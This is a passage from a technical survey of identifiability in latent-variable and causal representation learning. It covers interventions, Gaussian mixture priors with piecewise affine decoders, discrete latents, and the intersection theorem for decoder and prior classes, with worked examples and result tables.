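In *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that nonlinear influences between latents create a similar ambiguity. If part of the parents' effect on a latent is the same in every environment, the decoder can absorb that part. To exclude this, they require an environment in which the parents' effect disappears. The condition applies to each latent separately, so a latent that meets it is identifiable even if its parents are not. Their method first recovers the noise variables, using the permutation result of Sorrenson and colleagues.

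The results leave different amounts of mixing after the second step.

| What can remain mixed | Information available |
|---|---|
| Nothing; only order, scale and sometimes the zero point are open | Perfect interventions or do-interventions on every latent, independent supports, or paired shifts of one latent each |
| Each latent with its ancestors | Soft interventions on every latent |
| Latents in the same group | Paired shifts of whole groups, or interventions that make only some supports independent |

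Mixing with ancestors preserves the causal direction, since the latent learned for the ball may also encode the robot's position, but the latent learned for the robot can't encode the ball's position. Within a group, any latent can mix with any other.

### Simulations with nonlinear decoders

Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to tell observational samples from interventional ones, with its last layer restricted to the difference of squares derived above, and compared it with an ordinary VAE. In the settings below, each latent received one perfect intervention that also shifted its mean.

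| Data | MCC | R squared | MCC of the VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 latents, 100 measurements | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 10 latents, 20 measurements | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Images of 2 balls (4 latents) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Images of 10 balls (20 latents) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The learned graphs were less accurate for ten balls, averaging 11 errors in graphs of about 40 arrows. The mean shifts also mattered in practice. On data with a linear decoder and perfect interventions that didn't shift the mean, the nonlinear network reached an MCC of 0.05, while a version with a linear encoder reached 0.90. The theorem covers this case, so the failure comes from training, which often gets stuck far from the best solution.

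Causally related latents can sometimes be separated without interventions. In *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, Xu, Yao and colleagues study scenes where some latents are missing from each image, as when a fish swims out of the frame. For Gaussian latents and a piecewise linear decoder, they prove that the latents can be recovered up to a linear transformation, a result related to work on mixture priors. They then choose the representation with the fewest active latents. With five dependent latents, adding a sparsity penalty raised the average correlation between matched latents from 0.52 to 0.91.

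### When an intervention hits several latents

Most of these theorems assume that each intervention has a single target, but a perfect fit doesn't confirm this. Suppose one action increases both the robot's position z₁ and the ball's position z₂ by one unit, and another moves only the ball. A model trained with one target per action can still fit the data perfectly by learning ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₂ − z₁. The first action then changes only ẑ₁ and the second only ẑ₂, so the assumption appears to hold even though the learned latents are wrong.

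For linear models, Squires and colleagues propose a partial test for whether an intervention targets more than one latent. An intervention on one latent changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank one if the target has no parents, and of rank two otherwise. A rank above two therefore means the intervention had more than one target. In simulations with 2,500 samples, the test distinguished 500 models with single targets from 500 with double targets much better than guessing. But if no latent influences another, an intervention on two latents also gives rank two. With only two latents, the rank can't exceed two, so the test can't detect multiple targets.

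Other theorems allow an intervention to target several latents at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) proves identifiability for linear decoders under do-interventions of this kind. Theorems based on mechanism sparsity allow unknown, overlapping targets if the graph is sparse enough.

### Single-cell data

Biologists can intervene on thousands of cells by altering their genes, but they can't tell in advance how many latent processes each change affects. Squires and colleagues analyzed 90,000 lung cancer cells with 83 different mutations of the KRAS gene, treating each mutation as an intervention on a single latent. Several mutations at positions known to drive cancer targeted latents with many descendants in the learned graph. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the true latents, and they describe their results on real cells as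 exploratory. When they simulated data from a model fitted to ten of the mutations, they used between one million and 100 million samples because the effects were small.

Many processes don't respond to any of the available perturbations, so Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction*, divide the latents into a responsive group and a background group, and let both evolve over time. Their theorem recovers the responsive latents up to order, scale and shift if, for each of them, some perturbation removes the influence of its parents. It recovers the background latents only up to an invertible affine map.

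The background result appears too strong. If two background latents don't depend on their own past, they have the same Gaussian distribution under every perturbation. The distance-dependent rotation from the earlier VAE example, which isn't affine, then still gives a perfect fit. On data from CRISPR gene-editing experiments, the paper's method predicted responses to unseen perturbations better than existing methods did. This supports using it for prediction, but doesn't test whether it found the true latents.

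Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, instead assume that the causal graph and the targets are known and ask how best to estimate the latents from limited, noisy data. By sharing information across experiments, their method recovered the latents more accurately than the alternatives on partly simulated data based on a protein-signaling network. Its decoder is linear with perpendicular columns, so the method doesn't have to solve the nonlinear first step.

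## Data without labels, from mixture priors (2022 to 2026)

Most of the results so far use information besides the observations, such as time segments, labels, actions or interventions. Often only the photographs are available. They may still fall into groups, for example because the robot spends some days near the tree and others near the gate, but nobody has recorded which photograph belongs to which group.

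Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, show that such data can be enough if the decoder is restricted. Their prior is a Gaussian mixture,

p(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where component j has weight wⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ, and nobody needs to know the number of components. The component behind an observation plays the role of the auxiliary variable u, except that it stays hidden. The latents may depend on each other even within a component.

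Their decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into regions and applies f(z) = Az + b in each, with a separate A and b for each region. Networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, compute functions of this kind. The observations may contain noise with a known distribution. The proof removes this noise as the iVAE proof does, so we leave it out from here on.

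Neither assumption is enough alone. An unrestricted decoder can turn any Gaussian mixture into any other by converting percentiles, as in Darmois's construction. If the prior is unrestricted and there are as many latents as measurements, any piecewise affine decoder that maps one-to-one onto the whole data space can fit the data, because we can compute the latents with the decoder's inverse and use their distribution as the prior.

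### A small region reveals the whole mixture

Take one latent with the prior 0.3 N(−1, 1) + 0.7 N(1, 1), and a decoder that leaves positive values unchanged and halves negative ones. Near x = 1, the data have the density of the prior itself. Near x = −1, they have the density of

0.3 N(−0.5, 0.25) + 0.7 N(0.5, 0.25),

which is the prior squeezed by a factor of two. In each region the formula contains both components, although the decoder uses that region's rule for only part of each.

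We can recover the formula from the region because Gaussian densities are analytic, meaning they equal their Taylor series. If we know an analytic function on a short interval, we know all its derivatives at a point, and these determine the function everywhere (this is called analytic continuation). We can therefore recover a complete Gaussian mixture from the data density near x = 1. Teicher had already proved that a finite Gaussian mixture has only one set of weights, means and covariances, up to the order of the components.

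Suppose two models fit the same data, and both decoders are affine and one-to-one on some small region. In that region, each model's density is an affine image of its own latent mixture. The two densities agree there, so their continuations agree everywhere. An affine map therefore takes one latent mixture to the other. If there are more measurements than latents, the noiseless data lie on flat pieces whose dimension equals the number of latents, and the same argument applies within one piece.

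Kivva and colleagues require the true decoder to be one-to-one on some such region, and they have to show that the rival decoder is too, which they do by counting the latents that produce each observation. If s latents produce each observation in a region, the density there is a sum of s complete images of the mixture. Each image integrates to one, so the continued density integrates to s. The data determine s, so it is the same for both models.

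A decoder can satisfy the requirement without being injective. For example, max(0, z) sends every negative latent to zero, but the observations above zero still determine the whole mixture, including any component centered below zero. The function |z| fails the requirement because every positive observation could have come from either of two latents. Under |z|, a mixture of three Gaussians with equal weights and variances and means of −2, −1 and 3 gives the same data distribution as the same mixture with means of −2, 1 and 3. No affine map relates the two mixtures, since the gaps between neighboring means are 1 and 4 in the first and 3 and 2 in the second.

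### From the latent distribution to the decoder

Recovering the latent distribution up to an affine map is weaker than linear equivalence, because the distance-dependent rotation from the earlier VAE example preserves the latent distribution but isn't affine. Kivva and colleagues rule out such maps by assuming that both decoders are continuous and injective.

After an affine change of one model's latents, both models have the same latent mixture. The map v between their latents is then continuous and piecewise affine, and it leaves the mixture unchanged. Suppose v is a different affine map on each side of a crease.

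1. By the argument for small regions, each rule by itself maps the whole mixture onto itself. It can only exchange components with one another.
2. Because v is continuous, the two rules agree along the crease. Applying one and then undoing the other gives a map that fixes every point of the crease and also leaves the mixture unchanged.
3. Repeating this map often enough returns every component to its place. A stretch or a shear would distort the components further with each repetition, so the map must be the identity or a reflection across the crease.
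4. A reflection would fold the latent space along the crease, so that different latents gave the same result. Injectivity excludes this.

So the two rules are the same, there is no crease, and v is affine. Kivva and colleagues overlook shears in their written proof, but the covariances exclude them, as in point 3.

This step requires an injective decoder. Kivva and colleagues give two continuous decoders that turn the same mixture into the same data but are not related by any affine map. Each is one-to-one only in some regions, so the latent distribution is identifiable but the decoder is not.

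The theorem also covers a mixture with one component, which is the prior of the standard VAE. With this prior, a continuous, injective, piecewise affine decoder is identifiable up to a rotation or reflection of the latents, and a shift and scale if the prior doesn't fix them. This doesn't contradict the earlier negative results, because a decoder that undoes the distance-dependent rotation is not piecewise affine. However, a large enough ReLU network can approximate that decoder as closely as we like, which affects how useful the theorem is in practice.

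### Two clusters can fix the axes

Without further assumptions, the affine map can't be reduced, since an affine image of a Gaussian mixture is another Gaussian mixture. For the permutation step, Kivva and colleagues assume that the latents are independent within each component, so that every covariance is diagonal. If ẑ = Az + b, two matched components have covariances Σ̂ⱼ = AΣⱼAᵀ, and therefore

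Σ̂₁Σ̂₂⁻¹ = A(Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹)A⁻¹.

Both Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ and Σ̂₁Σ̂₂⁻¹ are diagonal, and the diagonal entries of the first are the ratios of each latent's variances in the two components. By the equation, the columns of A are eigenvectors of the second matrix, with these ratios as eigenvalues. If the ratios all differ, its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, so A can only reorder and rescale the latents. The zero point of each latent is also undetermined.

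A change in variances between clusters excludes a rotation here, just as a change between labeled conditions did in the iVAE. Two components can be enough for any number of latents, whereas the number of conditions in the iVAE's theorem grows with the number of latents. The iVAE needs many conditions to make the map linear because it allows almost any injective decoder. Here the piecewise affine decoder makes the map linear.

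### How well trained models agree

Kivva and colleagues first tested very small models, with one latent, two or three mixture components and a network of at most two ReLU units. They computed the likelihood numerically on a grid of parameters. In all 50 simulations, only the true parameters and those equivalent to them gave the highest likelihood. Some of the decoders were not injective, so the theorem's conditions are not always necessary.

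They then trained larger models several times and computed the MCC between runs, before and after the best affine alignment. VaDE and MFC-VAE are autoencoders with mixture priors. The simulated data had two latents and two measurements, and the models of handwritten digits had five latents. The digit results in the table are ranges over three architectures and, for MFC-VAE, also over two types of unit.

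| Data and model | MCC before alignment | MCC after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel with three clusters, VaDE | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Three sets of random parallelograms, VaDE | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Handwritten digits, MFC-VAE | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Handwritten digits, iVAE with digit labels | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.87 to 0.88 |

The scores after alignment agree well with the affine result, and on the digits the model without labels did about as well as the iVAE with labels. *I Don't Need u* had already reported similar stability in 2021. The scores before alignment support the permutation step much less. According to Kivva and colleagues, MFC-VAE with diagonal covariances falls under their stronger theorem, so its runs should match coordinate by coordinate, but an MCC of 0.7 is far from a match. The variances may not have differed enough between clusters, or training may have stopped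 short of the best fit. All these scores measure agreement between runs and don't show whether the model recovered the true latents.

### Equal Gaussians at −1 and +1

The proof for the decoder used continuity to connect one piece to the next. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, replaces this with a condition on the symmetry of the latent mixture. A symmetry here is an affine map that leaves the mixture as a whole unchanged. Two Gaussians with variance one, equal weights and means of −1 and +1 have such a symmetry, because flipping the sign of z exchanges them. If the weights are instead 0.3 at −1 and 0.7 at +1, the flip moves the larger weight to −1 and so changes the mixture. The identity is then the only affine map that leaves the mixture unchanged.

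One of Wu's examples shows why this matters. The decoder has three pieces:

f(z) = z for z < −1, 3z for −1 < z < 1, and 2z for z > 1.

The true decoder jumps at −1 and at 1. It also isn't injective, since −2 could come from z = −2 or z = −2/3. A rival decoder uses the same rule for |z| ≤ 1, but gives −2z for z < −1 and −z for z > 1. Whenever |z| > 1, it maps −z to the value the true decoder gives for z. With equal weights, the latents z and −z are equally common, so the two models produce exactly the same data distribution. Their latents agree when |z| ≤ 1 and have opposite signs when |z| > 1, so no affine map relates them.

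Unequal weights exclude the rival, but a slight inequality is hard to detect. Wu calculates how many observations a likelihood-ratio test needs to choose the true decoder over the rival in about 84% of runs. The test needs 29 observations when the weights are 0.66 and 0.34, but 29,211 when they are 0.505 and 0.495. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference between the weights.

### One piece at a time

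Wu assumes that the latent and data spaces have the same number of dimensions and that the decoder has finitely many pieces, each of them invertible. The results come in four stages.

The first stage recovers the latent distribution up to an affine map, using boundaries in the data space where a piece starts or stops contributing. In the example with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, only the left piece produces observations below −3, and the continued density there has Gaussians with variance one at −1 and 1. Just above −3, the middle piece also contributes, adding Gaussians with variance nine at −3 and 3. This added part is the whole latent mixture stretched by three. The argument does not require the decoder to be one-to-one on either side of the boundary.

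A rival model that fits the data must have exactly one piece that appears at the same boundary, and this piece must add the same two Gaussians. An affine map therefore takes the rival's latent mixture to the true one. This argument works only if there is a boundary at which a single piece starts or stops. In both models, every combination of a piece and a component must also give a different Gaussian, because otherwise we could not tell which piece produced a given Gaussian.

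The second stage recovers the decoder and requires every piece to have such a boundary of its own. In the example, the left piece stops at −1 and the right one starts at 2. After an affine change of latents, each rival piece can differ from its true counterpart only by a symmetry of the mixture. If the mixture has no symmetry other than the identity, each rival piece equals its true counterpart. With equal weights, the outer pieces could change sign while the middle one did not, which produced the rival decoder.

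The third stage needs no new assumptions. Once we know the prior and the decoder up to one affine map, we also know the posterior, the distribution of the latents given an observation. In the example, with weights 0.3 at −1 and 0.7 at +1, an observation of −2 has about a 55% chance of coming from z = −2 and a 45% chance of coming from z = −2/3. A rival model that meets the conditions gives the same probabilities to the corresponding latents. Only the fourth stage, which recovers the single latent behind each observation, requires an injective decoder.

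| What the data determine | Conditions of Kivva and colleagues | Conditions of Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distribution, up to an affine map | The decoder is one-to-one on some region, and almost no observation has infinitely many latents | Distinct Gaussians in both models, and a boundary where one piece changes |
| Decoder, up to an affine map | Both decoders are continuous and injective | Also such a boundary for every piece, and no symmetry of the mixture |
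| Posterior | Follows from the decoder | Follows from the decoder |
| Latent of each observation | Follows from injectivity | Also an injective decoder |
| Reduction to order, scale and shift | Diagonal covariances with distinct variance ratios | The same |

The boundary condition can hold even if no observation has a unique latent. Wu constructs a continuous decoder with four pieces in which every observation has exactly two latents, yet each piece has its own boundary. The decoder |z| doesn't satisfy the condition, because both its pieces start contributing at zero. Under |z|, the latent distributions ½N(1, 1) + ½N(3, 4) and ½N(−1, 1) + ½N(3, 4) give the same data distribution, although neither has a symmetry and no affine map relates them.

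The theorems of Kivva and colleagues cover some cases that Wu's don't. An injective decoder can violate Wu's requirement that the Gaussians be distinct. For example, let f(z) = z for negative latents and z + 10 for positive ones, with two components of equal variance whose means are 10 apart. The second piece then shifts the lower component onto the upper one, which the first piece leaves in place. Such coincidences have probability zero if the parameters are drawn independently from continuous distributions, but Wu only conjectures that the boundary conditions are typical for continuous decoders. Wu also requires the latents and the data to have the same dimension, which is a more serious restriction because an image has far more pixels than latents. The theorems of Kivva and colleagues allow the data to have more dimensions than the latents.

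### Hidden states and absent variation

A time series can also supply the missing labels. In the model of Hälvä and Hyvärinen, a hidden state changes from one time step to the next with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own distribution of latents. They use a 2016 theorem by Gassiat and colleagues, by which the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines each state's distribution of observations. The theorem requires a known number of states and an invertible matrix of transition probabilities. The recovered states can then replace the observed conditions of the iVAE.

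The transition matrix isn't invertible if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, because all its rows are then equal. The data are then an ordinary mixture with no dependence over time, and the theorem gives no way to separate its components. So the hidden Markov model relies on dependence over time and allows a general invertible decoder, while Kivva and colleagues don't need that dependence but restrict the decoder. Hälvä and Hyvärinen fit their model by alternating between estimating the probabilities of the states and updating the parameters.

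Mixtures raise a further problem if some latents don't vary within a component. If the robot stays at its charging station on some days, its position is constant in the cluster for those days, so the component's covariance is not invertible. Such a component, called degenerate, occupies only a line or a plane in the latent space, so data from a region elsewhere contain no information about it. Kivva and colleagues' definition of mixtures includes degenerate components, but their proof assumes that every covariance is invertible. Wu describes a 2026 extension to degenerate components by Danru Xu, Sébastien Lachapelle and Sara Magliacane, which still requires a continuous, injective, piecewise affine decoder and adds a sparsity condition on the encoder.

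### Discrete latents need no linear step

If the latents themselves are discrete, there are no rotations to exclude. Suppose a patient either has an illness or doesn't, and tests give positive or negative results that are independent given the patient's state. Two tests give a table with three free probabilities, but the model has five unknowns: how common the illness is, and each test's chance of a positive result in each state. With three tests, both counts are seven.

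Let P be the 2 × 2 table of joint probabilities for the first two tests, and let P₊ be the same table restricted to cases where the third test is also positive. Independence gives

P = A D Bᵀ and P₊ = A D C Bᵀ.

The columns of A and B hold the probabilities of the first and second test's results in each state. The diagonal matrix D holds the probabilities of the two states, and C holds the third test's chance of a positive result in each. From P alone, we can't separate A from an invertible matrix multiplied into it. But if the first two tests are informative, we can compute

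P₊P⁻¹ = A C A⁻¹,

so the columns of A are eigenvectors. If the third test is informative too, the entries of C differ, which makes the eigenvectors unique up to scale. The scale is also known, because each column must add up to one. Only the order of the two states remains open. This is the same calculation as for the two diagonal covariances, but no earlier step had to make the relation between the models linear.

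The probabilities for three tests form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, and the calculation splits it into one term for each hidden state. A 1977 theorem by Kruskal gives general conditions under which such a decomposition is unique. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) builds on this kind of result to study generative models with several layers of binary latents. Its conditions require the layers to get smaller with depth.

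A permutation of the joint states need not be a permutation of the latents. For example, two binary latents have four joint states, and relabeling these can replace z₂ with a variable that records whether z₁ and z₂ differ. This mixes the latents without any rotation. Lee and Gu rule it out through the network's sparse structure, in which some variables depend on only one latent in the layer above.

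Kivva and colleagues face the same problem if several discrete variables, such as where the robot works and where the ball usually lies, together determine the mixture component. Under their conditions for the permutation step, they can recover these variables and their number if, for any two of the variables, each affects some latent that the other doesn't. They also have to choose the description with the most discrete variables, since merging two into one wouldn't change the data.

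### What the data can say about the assumptions

One objection to these theorems is that they replace labels with assumptions about the prior and the decoder that we could only partly check, even with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. The model requires the density to be a Gaussian mixture within each small region, so a uniform distribution would refute it. Yet the parallelograms in the experiments of Kivva and colleagues were uniform before noise was added, and the models still fitted them well enough to give stable results.

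This is a general difficulty with finite data. A Gaussian mixture with enough components can approximate any distribution even with an identity decoder, and so can a single Gaussian with a large enough ReLU network as its decoder. The first model's latents form many clusters and the second's form one, yet both can fit the same dataset about equally well. Under the theorems, two such models can't produce exactly the same data distribution, but the difference may be too small to detect.

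Kivva and colleagues prefer a simple mixture with a simple decoder when the data have clusters, and expect training to find such a model more reliably. Simplicity then helps determine the model, and Wu's stability theorem makes this explicit by bounding the number of pieces and components. It also requires every condition to hold by a fixed margin. Within this class, models with nearly the same data distribution must have nearly the same decoders and latent distributions, up to a rotation or reflection. Wu notes that no such result holds for an unlimited number of pieces. The theorem also gives no threshold for how close the data distributions have to be.

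We can check some of the conditions in a trained model by computing whether its mixture is close to symmetric, whether any of its Gaussians nearly coincide, and whether each piece has its own boundary. Wu recommends these checks and notes that the usual training objective enforces none of the conditions. The checks can show that a fitted model is ambiguous, but a good result applies to the true process only if that process belongs to the assumed class.

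Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that real processes may not be piecewise affine, even though ReLU networks and mixture priors are common choices for fitting data. If the robot's true position passes through a smoothly curved decoder, a ReLU network can approximate the images while the mixture prior accounts for part of the curvature. Retraining the model can show whether the result is stable, but every run makes the same assumption. A stronger test would be to move only the robot and check whether only one learned latent changes.

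## A general account of what remains (2022 to 2026)

Each earlier proof starts from one kind of model and identifies the maps between two models' latents that the data cannot exclude. Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a theorem that covers every model with injective decoders. For a given class of decoders and class of priors, the theorem uses two sets of invertible maps on the latent space. The first set contains every map of the form f̂⁻¹∘f, where f and f̂ are decoders in the class. The second contains every map that turns some prior in the class into the same prior or another one in the class. The model's indeterminacies are exactly the maps in both sets.

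The proof uses the earlier result that two models give the same data distribution exactly when the map v between their latents turns the first prior into the second. If they do, v is in the prior set, and it is in the decoder set by definition.

Conversely, suppose v is in both sets. Then v = f̂⁻¹∘f for some decoders f and f̂, and v turns some first prior into a second. Combining f with the first prior and f̂ with the second gives two models that fit the same data. This half of the proof requires that any decoder in the class can be paired with any prior in the class.

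Like that result, the theorem assumes injective decoders that all cover the same observations, and noise that can be ignored, so it doesn't apply to the non-injective decoders that Wu studies. Requiring decoders to cover the same observations is a mild restriction in practice, because two models that fit the same data already do so, except on sets of probability zero.

### The two steps as one intersection

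Each assumption in an identifiability proof shrinks one of the two sets. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) describe linear ICA this way in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Assuming a linear decoder leaves only the invertible matrices. Requiring independent latents with variance one reduces these to rotations and reflections, and allowing at most one Gaussian latent reduces them to reorderings and sign changes. They omit the sign changes, but flipping a latent's sign affects neither its variance nor its independence from the others.

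The iVAE's linear step instead restricts the priors and leaves the decoders almost unrestricted. Xi and Bloem-Reddy derive the linear relation between the statistics from the exponential-family form of the priors alone. The permutation step also requires smooth decoders and independent latents, which narrows the sets of allowed decoders and priors.

| Model | Decoder set | Prior set | In both sets |
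|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Invertible matrices | Maps that preserve the standard Gaussian | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear ICA | Invertible matrices | Maps between distributions with independent, non-Gaussian components | Reordering and rescaling |
| Standard VAE with any injective decoder | All invertible maps | Maps that preserve the standard Gaussian | The whole prior set, including the distance-dependent rotation |
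| iVAE with variances of one and enough changing means | All invertible maps | Rotations, reflections and shifts | The whole prior set |

The theorem describes the worst case in a class. If the priors include every distribution with independent latents of variance one, all rotations remain, because one of these priors is Gaussian. A model in this class with uniform latents may leave only reorderings and sign changes. Squires and Ravikumar therefore also define the two sets for a single model.

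Xi and Bloem-Reddy call their theory descriptive rather than constructive. Anyone applying it to a new model still has to work out the two sets, which was the hard part of the earlier proofs.

### Why a fixed prior removes scale

Scale is indeterminate in ICA but not in factor analysis because the two models allow different sets of priors. If we double z₁ and halve its column in the decoder matrix, the new latent has variance 4, which the fixed prior of factor analysis excludes. In ICA, if the set of priors contains the distribution of z₁ and places no limit on scale, it also contains the distribution of 2z₁, so we cannot rule out the change from the data.

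ICA's convention that each latent has variance one fixes the size of the scaling but not the order or signs of the latents. Fixing the whole prior can determine these too. Suppose z₁ has an exponential distribution and z₂ has an independent gamma distribution with a shape parameter other than 1. Swapping the latents or flipping a sign changes this prior, so a linear model with this prior fixed has no indeterminacy left.

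If the decoder is linear, a model that assumes the wrong shapes for the latent distributions usually cannot fit the data perfectly. A flexible nonlinear decoder can compensate for a wrong prior, so the data provide a much weaker check on whether the prior is correct.

### Freezing the priors across conditions

Xi and Bloem-Reddy propose two ways to reach strong identifiability, where the identity is the only map left. One keeps the iVAE's flexible decoder but freezes its priors, meaning that the natural parameters λ(u) have fixed values in a set of conditions. The map v must then preserve the latents' distribution in each of these conditions. Subtracting log densities, as in the linear step, gives

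(λ(u) − λ(u₀))·T(v(z)) = (λ(u) − λ(u₀))·T(z).

If the differences between the parameters span all dimensions, T(v(z)) equals T(z). If T also takes different values for different latents, v(z) = z. For Gaussian latents where only the variance changes, T(z) = z², so the signs of the latents would remain undetermined.

The theorem in the paper requires only that the parameters themselves span the space, which isn't enough. For example, Gaussian latents with variance one and means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) meet this condition, but the means lie on a line, and reflecting the latents across it preserves all three distributions.

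In the earlier example with means (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), rotating the model by 45 degrees gave an equally good fit but changed the means to (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 2.12). Fixing the means at their original values excludes the rotated model. With only the first two conditions, z₁ would still be unique, but z₂ could change in any way that preserved its Gaussian distribution at each value of z₁.

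Freezing the means resolves the case that the iVAE's permutation theorems do not cover, and it needs no more conditions than the linear step. But the information about the axes comes from the researcher's choice of means, not from the data. If the researcher freezes the means at the rotated values instead, the model still fits perfectly and its answer is still unique, but each learned latent mixes the two true ones.

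The data can rule out some wrong choices of the frozen means. For Gaussians with variance one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two conditions is half the squared distance between their means, and an invertible decoder doesn't change it. A perfect fit is therefore possible only if the frozen means form a triangle with sides of 1, 2 and √5. The data determine the triangle's shape, but not its position, its rotation, or whether it is mirrored.

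Xi and Bloem-Reddy also allow a model to learn its priors for part of training before freezing them, and they recommend publishing the frozen values. Without published values, two laboratories could freeze differently rotated means and each obtain a unique answer that differs from the other's. The priors for additional conditions can remain free, because the frozen ones already fix the latent space.

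### Monotone triangular decoders

The other way restricts the decoder and needs no conditions, although it requires as many latents as measurements. The decoder has the form

x₁ = f₁(z₁), x₂ = f₂(z₁, z₂), x₃ = f₃(z₁, z₂, z₃),

and so on, with each function increasing in its last latent. If f and f̂ have this form, so does f̂⁻¹∘f.

There is exactly one map of this form between any two distributions with positive densities, apart from sets of probability zero. This map, the Knöthe-Rosenblatt transport, matches conditional percentiles one coordinate at a time. The map from a distribution to itself is the identity, so a fixed prior with a positive density determines the latents uniquely. If the model instead learns the priors of independent latents, each latent is unique up to an increasing function.

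This is Darmois's construction with the order of the measurements fixed. The recovered latents depend heavily on that order. In the earlier example of two school tests, the model with three connections, x₁ = 2.24ẑ₁ and x₂ = 1.79ẑ₁ + 1.34ẑ₂, is triangular and starts with the arithmetic test. For a pupil with true abilities (1, 0), who therefore scores 2 and 1 above average, this model gives latents of 0.89 and −0.45. Starting with the reading test instead gives 0.45 and 0.89. Neither pair matches the true abilities, although each is unique within its own model.

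Triangular decoders can fit any distribution with a positive density using either order of the measurements, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the order chosen. Restricting the decoder to be triangular is reasonable if we already know that earlier measurements influence later ones but not the reverse, and that each measurement has its own independent source of variation.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove a similar theorem for sets of decoders that are optimal transport maps, which turn one distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost. They know of no flexible class of decoders that meets the theorem's conditions, because composing two optimal transport maps doesn't usually produce another one.

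A triangular decoder can still help with high-dimensional data if the same latents also generate a smaller set of measurements. For example, a patient's clinical measurements and gene activity might share the same latents. An indeterminacy then remains only if the decoder sets for both kinds of data allow it. If a triangular decoder fixes the latents behind the clinical data, it also fixes them for a VAE that models the genes.

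### What a task can tolerate

Whether an indeterminacy matters depends on how people use the latents. Xi (2022), a master's thesis on this theory, gives two examples where it does. Some psychologists explain intelligence by a single factor, g, and one person can't have two values of g. Similarly, if a latent represents cell size, the same cell can't have two values of it. For prediction, however, it can be enough to find any latents that represent the data well.

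Xi and Bloem-Reddy define a task as a rule for choosing points in the latent space and a rule for computing an output from the model, the data and those points. A task is identifiable if all models that give the same data distribution produce the same output. Strong identifiability makes every task identifiable. Without it, a task is still identifiable if its output stays the same under every remaining map of the latent space that preserves the data distribution.

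Suppose a researcher predicts the robot's battery level as w·z + c, and another model has latents ẑ = Az + b. The weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and a new constant give the same prediction for every image, and ordinary regression will find them. If the regression penalizes the squared weights, the predictions still match when A is a rotation, but not for every invertible matrix. Replacing z₁ with z₁³ also changes the linear predictions, although it doesn't mix z₁ with the other latents.

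Editing one factor requires more than linear equivalence. After a 45-degree rotation of the latents, adding 1 to ẑ₁ moves the robot by 0.71 and the ball by −0.71. If the models are permutation-equivalent, the same edit moves only one object, by a distance that depends on the model's units. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that two models produce the same edited image for every starting image, coordinate and amount only if their latents differ by at most a shift. Calling a coordinate "the robot's position" also requires permutation equivalence, and someone still has to find out which coordinate it is.

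The way a researcher specifies an edit can make it more robust. Suppose the researcher averages the latents of images with the robot on the left, does the same for images with the robot on the right, and uses the difference between the two averages as the edit. Under an affine map this difference changes along with the latents, so both models produce the same edited image. The edit may still move the ball if its position also differs between the two groups of images.

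For causal discovery, Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider two measurements, one of which causes the other. A nonlinear ICA model recovers two independent noise variables. If the measurement x₁ is the cause, it depends on one noise variable and is independent of the other. Transforming each noise variable separately preserves this independence, but a rotation makes x₁ depend on both. A rotation can also change a graph between latents. In the spring example, the two positions influence each other, but their sum and difference do not.

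Comparing magnitudes also requires knowing the scale. If a model measures the robot's position in meters and the ball's in centimeters, we can't tell from its latents which object moved further. Comparing two movements of the same object is easier, since their ratio doesn't depend on the unit.

In the table, "yes" means the task gives the same result under every map of that kind, once the researcher has matched any reordered coordinates.

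| Task | Rotation | Any affine map | Reordering and rescaling | Curved function of each latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating new images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear prediction without a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editing by a difference of averages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding similar images by latent distance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Changing one object alone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
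| Testing independence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio of one object's movements | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing the movements of two objects | No | No | No | No |
| Decoding a point chosen in advance | No | No | No | No |

Permutation equivalence can be less useful than linear equivalence for linear prediction if it identifies each latent only up to a nonlinear function.

### Random decoders and sparse features

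Squires and Ravikumar extend the intersection theorem to decoders that are themselves random. With such decoders, two models can fit the same data even though no relabeling of the hidden variable turns one into the other. Suppose a lamp is lit in half of all photographs. In one model, a hidden switch is on half the time and the lamp always follows it. In another, the switch is on three quarters of the time, and the lamp lights in two thirds of those cases and never when the switch is off. Both models fit, but in the second a dark photograph leaves an even chance that the switch is on, however its positions are labeled.

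To exclude such cases, Squires and Ravikumar require every decoder in the class to consist of an injective function followed by the same random step. This step must map different distributions to different distributions, as adding Gaussian noise with a known covariance does. The requirement rules out the pair of lamp models because no shared random step of this kind can produce both.

The extension also covers Gaussian mixtures in which the only latent is the component's index. An injective function maps this index to the component's mean and covariance, and the shared random step draws an observation from that Gaussian. The theorem then gives the known result that the mixture is unique up to the order of its components.

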